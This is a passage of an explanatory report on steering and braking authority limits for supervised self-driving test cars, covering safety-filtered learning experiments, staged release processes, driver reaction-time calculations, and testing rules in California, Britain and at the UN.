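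*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that software trained with a safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never causes a failure. The filter has to leave every safe command alone and stay on after training.

They tested this with a simulated robot car in two tasks, repeating each training run five times with different random numbers. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square of walls. The stricter of their two filters allowed a command only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car never hit anything during training, and it finished with rewards at least as high as those of cars trained without a filter.

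An authority limit on a test car meets neither condition. It blocks full braking even when that is the safe choice, and the developer intends to remove it. The proof therefore supports filters that take account of the situation, not fixed caps. *FAITH* (2026) describes a way to train such a filter as a neural network, which ideally leaves acceptable commands unchanged and alters others as little as possible. But what counts as acceptable is also learned and can be wrong, so a developer would still want a simple cap as a backup.

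Few experiments have used real vehicles, and the most relevant ones used small cars. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025), Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale race car on the track itself. A conventional controller drove, and the learning software could add at most about 9 degrees of steering at the front wheels and 2 m/s of speed. If the angle between the car's heading and its reference path exceeded a limit, a filter returned control to the conventional controller. The limit rose after every clean lap and fell whenever the car left the track.

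After 20 minutes of training, the car's lap times were up to 11.5% shorter than those of the best existing method. Software that learned without the conventional controller took three times as long to train and drove slightly slower. Software can evidently learn fast with capped commands, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the caps from the help of the controller. That controller already drove at racing speed, so small corrections were enough to explore the limits of the car's grip, whereas a test car with authority limits stays well away from the limits of its grip.

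Software may not need a real car to learn to control a skid. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained their driving software in simulation and transferred it to the same type of small car without further training. It beat a leading conventional controller and expert human drivers of radio-controlled cars. This is encouraging, but a racetrack has no pedestrians or traffic following behind.

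Takeovers can also distort what the software learns. Li, Wang and colleagues (*From Learning to Mastery*, 2025) trained an unmanned ground vehicle with a human who could intervene at any time. Their method gives the human's command a value of 1 and the command it replaced a value of −1, then spreads these values to similar situations. This works if the human is right, but drivers in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator experiment often resisted correct swerves. Training on such takeovers would teach the software that swerving had been a mistake.

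### Do limits slow development?

Li and colleagues list emergency braking among the rare events that software most needs to learn from but that are expensive and risky to collect data on. Limits on the test car make these events even rarer, so limits seem to slow development.

On the road, however, a developer loses little information because of the limits. According to Waymo's simulations, its operators prevented a contact about once every 226,000 miles in 2019. At that rate, collecting 300 such emergencies would take 68 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo's cars had driven on public roads since 2009. Google's prototypes had a higher rate in 2014 and 2015, about one prevented crash every 33,000 miles, but collecting 300 would still take 10 million miles. Even without the limits, the cars would not have completed many of these manoeuvres, because the operators would still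 have taken over.

Much of what a developer needs to fix also shows up in ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A developer can still collect most of the data from ordinary driving while the limits are on.

To measure how the authority limit affects learning software, a developer could train the same software in simulation with and without the limit and compare how fast each version learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) measures learning speed by the number of training steps until the reward reaches 90% of its peak. The developer could then check how each version behaves once the limit is removed.

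The argument from rarity doesn't hold for needless emergency manoeuvres, which can be common, as the investigation of Cruise's hard braking suggests. A developer who caps braking won't learn how people behind the car respond to needless hard stops. That response largely determines how much harm such a stop does, and so how strict the cap should be. Track tests don't include this response, and simulations rely on assumptions about it.

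Recordings of human drivers braking hard give some evidence of how people nearby respond, but people may respond differently to an automated car. In all three of Waymo's contacts with pedestrians and cyclists, one actual and two simulated, the pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car after it stopped in a way they may not have expected. Measuring the response directly would mean letting test cars brake needlessly in front of people who never agreed to take part, so a developer should be willing to leave this question unanswered.

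## When are the limits lifted, and what do the rules require?

A developer normally widens the limits in steps, as tests show that the safety driver can handle larger errors or that the software rarely makes them. Limits meant to give a driver time to react lose their purpose once nobody is at the wheel. Regulators leave most of these decisions to the developer. As of late 2026, the rules for supervised test cars in California and Britain require a driver who can take over, but they don't cap how hard the car may steer or brake.

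### A staged release

Few developers publish how they decide that a prototype is ready for the next stage. One exception is UNICARagil, a German research project that built four driverless vehicles from scratch. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* describes its five stages. The team first drove the vehicles manually on a test site at about 5 km/h, then without that speed limit. Next it tested the automated functions on closed ground with safety drivers, then rehearsed the demonstration without guests. In May 2023 it showed the vehicles driving themselves on a test track, three of them with passengers.

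Before each stage, a committee decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The engineers had agreed early in the project on the evidence the committee would need, such as safety analyses, test results and a signed release for each component. An independent certification agency recommended for or against each release. Agreeing on the evidence in advance makes it harder to lower the standard when a deadline approaches.

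UNICARagil's process ended on the track. *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development*, by Strauß, Pinke and colleagues, describes how the German supplier Continental prepared a small shuttle for a particular route. The team divided the route into segments and looked for hazards in each. Where parked vehicles could hide a pedestrian, they lowered the shuttle's speed and told the safety operator to pay special attention. They also used the operator's reaction time to calculate how far the shuttle had to stay from objects.

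Neither process covers widening the steering and braking limits on public roads. The table gives a reasonable sequence, based on the tests described in earlier sections.

| Step | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| From simulation to the track | The checker blocks every excessive, outdated or corrupted command that engineers inject on a test bench. |
| From the track to public roads, with tight limits | Safety drivers correct the worst errors the limits allow, without knowing when to expect them. The override works even when the driving computer has crashed. |
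| From tight to wider limits | Drivers pass the same fault-injection tests at the new limit. Their takeovers on the road are fast enough for it, and the software seldom requests needless emergency manoeuvres. |
| From wider limits to full authority | The car completes emergency manoeuvres on the track. On the road, the software's requests would prevent more harm than they cause. |
| From full authority to an empty driver's seat | Replayed takeovers show that the driver hardly ever prevented a collision. The car detects its own failures and stops safely. |

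The evidence also has to come from the conditions in which the wider limit will apply. Uber's tests at 25 mph after the Tempe crash, for example, could not show whether it was safe to remove the delay before emergency braking at 45 mph.

### When the driver no longer justifies the limit

A higher steering limit leaves the driver less time to react. If the car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, the driver corrects at 3 m/s² and there is no jerk limit, a lateral acceleration cap of 1.2 m/s² gives the driver one second to react before the error takes the car out of its lane. At 2 m/s² the driver has 0.71 seconds, and at 3 m/s² 0.53 seconds.

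The average driver in the Ingolstadt simulator needed about 0.8 seconds. So at some limit between 1.2 and 2 m/s², the developer can no longer argue that the driver will keep the car in its lane, however good the fault-injection results are. To justify any wider limit, the developer needs evidence that the software rarely makes such an error.

Suppose the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the software makes a needless hard swerve less than once per 100,000 miles. This requires about 300,000 miles without one, which would take a fleet of 50 cars 60 days if each drove 100 miles a day. The limits can stay on during this time, because the developer only has to count the needless hard swerves the software would have made without them.

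But once per 100,000 miles may be too often. If one needless hard swerve in ten causes a crash, these swerves alone would cause a crash every million miles, about a third of the human crash rate implied by the University of Michigan team's figures. To reduce that to a thirtieth of the human rate, the developer would need three million miles without a needless hard swerve, which would take the same fleet 600 days.

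The software will also change many times in 600 days, and each new version weakens the evidence from the old ones. A developer can run the new version on old recordings to check whether it detects hazards that aren't there. Using shadow mode in a larger fleet also helps. Even so, a developer can usually justify full braking long before full swerving, because needless braking does less harm and so doesn't have to be as rare.

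### With nobody at the wheel

If the car's braking is capped at 4 m/s², a safety driver can still press the pedal harder. Without a driver on board, the cap only makes the car worse at stopping. From 45 mph, a car needs 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s² and 51 metres at 4 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 29 metres ahead, the capped car hits them at almost 30 mph.

A driverless car therefore needs full authority in an emergency, but some limits serve other purposes and should stay. Continental limited its shuttle's acceleration to 3.5 m/s² to protect standing passengers. A checker should still block outdated and corrupted commands like the one that steered TuSimple's truck into a barrier.

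However, the checker can no longer block every sharp turn of the wheel, because some will be necessary. It needs its own information about the road to distinguish a necessary swerve from a faulty one. After blocking a command, it must also make sure that something else steers and brakes the car, since doing nothing is safe only while a driver is ready to act.

The backup may even need more authority than the system it replaces. Strauß and colleagues give the example of a shuttle that normally brakes at up to 3.5 m/s². If its main brake fails, the shuttle keeps moving towards any obstacle ahead until the backup takes over, so they recommend that the backup be able to brake at 5 m/s² or more. At 30 km/h, the harder braking makes up for a delay of about 0.36 seconds, if the brakes act instantly.

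### Should the car have full authority before the driver leaves?

It is safer for a developer to lift the limits and remove the safety driver at different times. If both happen on the same day, the supervised miles come from a car that behaves differently in emergencies from the driverless one. The car would also make its first full-force swerve on a public road with nobody on board to deal with the consequences.

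A safety driver can do little about a full-force swerve. Drivers react too late to stop a false one, and in the simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues they often interfered with correct ones. This is a good reason not to count on the driver as protection against such swerves, but the driver can still brake when the software fails to, correct a slow drift, and regain control of a car that has ended up in the wrong lane.

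A developer should first show on a track that the full manoeuvres work, then allow full braking on public roads with a driver on board, and then allow swerving. The driver should stay on board until the software has driven enough miles for the developer to know how often it reacts needlessly.

A period of 50,000 supervised miles won't show much about real emergencies. Waymo's operators prevented a contact about once every 226,000 miles in 2019, and at that rate the period would probably include none. If the car makes no needless swerves in those miles, the developer can conclude only that their true rate is probably below one per 17,000 miles.

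### A monitor with only a stop button

A developer can also move the safety driver to the passenger seat and provide only a stop button. The safety driver can then stop a car that fails to brake or behaves strangely, but can't cancel needless braking or steer the car back into its lane.

Suppose a faulty command instantly produces a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and the person on board reacts after one second. If that person is a driver, they steer back at 3 m/s². If they are a monitor, they press the button, which straightens the wheels and brakes the car at 7 m/s². The table shows how far sideways the car ends up from its original path in each case.

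| Speed | Driver steers back | Monitor stops the car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.0 m | 2.9 m |
| 25 mph | 3.0 m | 3.9 m |
| 45 mph | 3.0 m | 5.8 m |

Up to about 16 mph, stopping works as well as steering. At higher speeds the car travels farther in the wrong direction before it stops. To keep the car in its lane, the developer would have to lower the lateral acceleration cap from 1.2 m/s² to about 0.65 m/s² at 25 mph and about 0.44 m/s² at 45 mph. A developer that replaces the driver with a monitor therefore needs a tighter steering limit, unless it has already shown that the software doesn't need one.

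Continental's shuttle had no steering wheel or brake pedal, so its engineers had to consider from the start how an operator could take over in time. They calculated that a steering fault causing a lateral acceleration of 6.5 m/s² would put the shuttle 1.5 metres off course in 0.7 seconds, before an operator could react. Even immediate emergency braking would not prevent a crash then. Strauß and colleagues add that a sudden movement can stop a standing operator from reaching the emergency button.

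The engineers therefore capped how fast the wheels could turn, and the shuttle automatically checked that they stayed within this cap. A second check compared the actual steering angle with the requested one. Either check could stop the shuttle without the operator. The operator remained responsible for slower problems, which someone with only a stop button can realistically handle.

### Rules for test cars

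California has some of the most detailed testing rules. Officials approved a new version on 28 April 2026, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a test driver who monitors the road and the system and can take over immediately. Before testing on public roads, the developer must test under controlled conditions that resemble the intended ones as closely as is practical. The developer must also describe its safety case and train its drivers to recover from hazardous situations. The provisions on supervised testing don't limit steering, braking or jerk.

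Before applying for a permit to test without a driver, the developer of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles with a driver. Developers of heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be in other states. The rules don't require the car to have the same steering and braking authority during those miles as it will have without the driver.

In California, a test driver must be in the driver's seat and able to take physical control of the car, so a person monitoring from the passenger seat doesn't count as one. A developer who wants to use such a monitor needs the driverless permit.

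In Britain, developers don't need a permit for supervised trials. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023), the law requires a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to override it. The code recommends testing in simulation first, then on a closed track, then on public roads. It doesn't cap manoeuvres. It allows the operator to have only an emergency stop control if the vehicle stays off public roads and can't exceed 15 mph. In the example above, stopping and steering back work equally well at about that speed.

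A car with a remote operator may need stricter limits because the connection adds a delay. Without a jerk limit, the car's deviation grows with the square of the time before the operator corrects it. Adding a 0.2-second delay to a one-second reaction makes the deviation 44% larger, and the 1.2 m/s² cap would have to fall to about 0.9 m/s².

The government revised its code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (Department for Transport, 2019), on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the code's change log. Driverless services come under a separate pilot scheme. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, contrasts this scheme with the code, which requires a safety driver at all times, and lists 15 May 2026 as the date the scheme's legal basis was due to take effect.

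*Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), an industry standard from BSI, Britain's national standards body, sets requirements for safety cases when a safety driver or operator is in the vehicle. It covers how a developer shows that the override is reliable, including in emergencies, which is essential for any limit that depends on the driver.

In the United States, the main guidance is SAE International's J3018, a recommended practice for road tests whose latest edition dates from December 2020. It applies to prototypes with a test driver on board and excludes driver assistance, remote driving and tests on closed courses. Its published summary includes no cap on manoeuvres, but SAE International recommends that developers allow changes to the software's tuning during a test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. Developers should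 require the same approval for raising a steering limit, so that an engineer in the car can't do it on the spot.

### Rules for cars on sale

The rules that do cap manoeuvres, such as UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, apply to production cars. Regulation 171 governs the approval of those cars and doesn't bind a prototype, but a test-car developer can borrow its limits. Later amendments let the system start some manoeuvres itself, such as lane changes. This makes the driver's task more like a safety driver's, because the car may turn when the driver hasn't asked it to.

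In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to use software updates to test unfinished driver-assistance systems in customers' cars without approval. Customers don't have a safety driver's training, so a limit calculated for professionals could be too generous for them.

The UN has prepared a separate regulation for cars that drive without supervision. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved it in June. The regulation was not yet in force in early December. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the participating countries do.

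The drafts GRVA adopted rely more on the manufacturer's safety case, its safety management and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits cars with full emergency authority, since no single cap could be right for every emergency. It also requires an approval authority to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence is good enough.

### What developers disclose

No robotaxi developer appears to have published the steering, braking or jerk limits of its supervised test cars in 2025 or 2026, or the evidence it requires before widening them. Aurora described the purpose of its limits in 2022, and the Munich team listed the quantities it limits in EDGAR. Waymo has said every software change goes through simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads. But *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* noted in 2024 that Waymo had not disclosed its criteria for moving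 from the track to the road or for removing the safety driver.

The public knows Uber's figures of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ mainly because the NTSB investigated a death. Without such figures, outsiders can't check whether a company's limits match its drivers' reaction times, or whether the company lifted those limits too early.

California's new rules will provide some data, but less about takeovers than before. Developers no longer have to report every disengagement; they have to report a takeover only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. The reaction times of Google's and Mercedes-Benz's drivers came from the old reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that those reports didn't provide meaningful safety insights.

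Developers must also report hard braking by the software on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s. The developer must state what kind of object the software was braking for, or that it recognised none. This could help the regulator find false positives.

A car with a braking cap of 5 m/s² or less will never produce such a report, however often its software requests an emergency stop. Hard braking by the safety driver doesn't count either. The required details don't include the cap, so an empty report may come from a car that never brakes needlessly or from one that isn't allowed to brake hard. The California DMV also requires a year of these reports with an application for driverless testing. The DMV could remove the ambiguity by asking developers to state the cap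 and count the requests that exceeded it.
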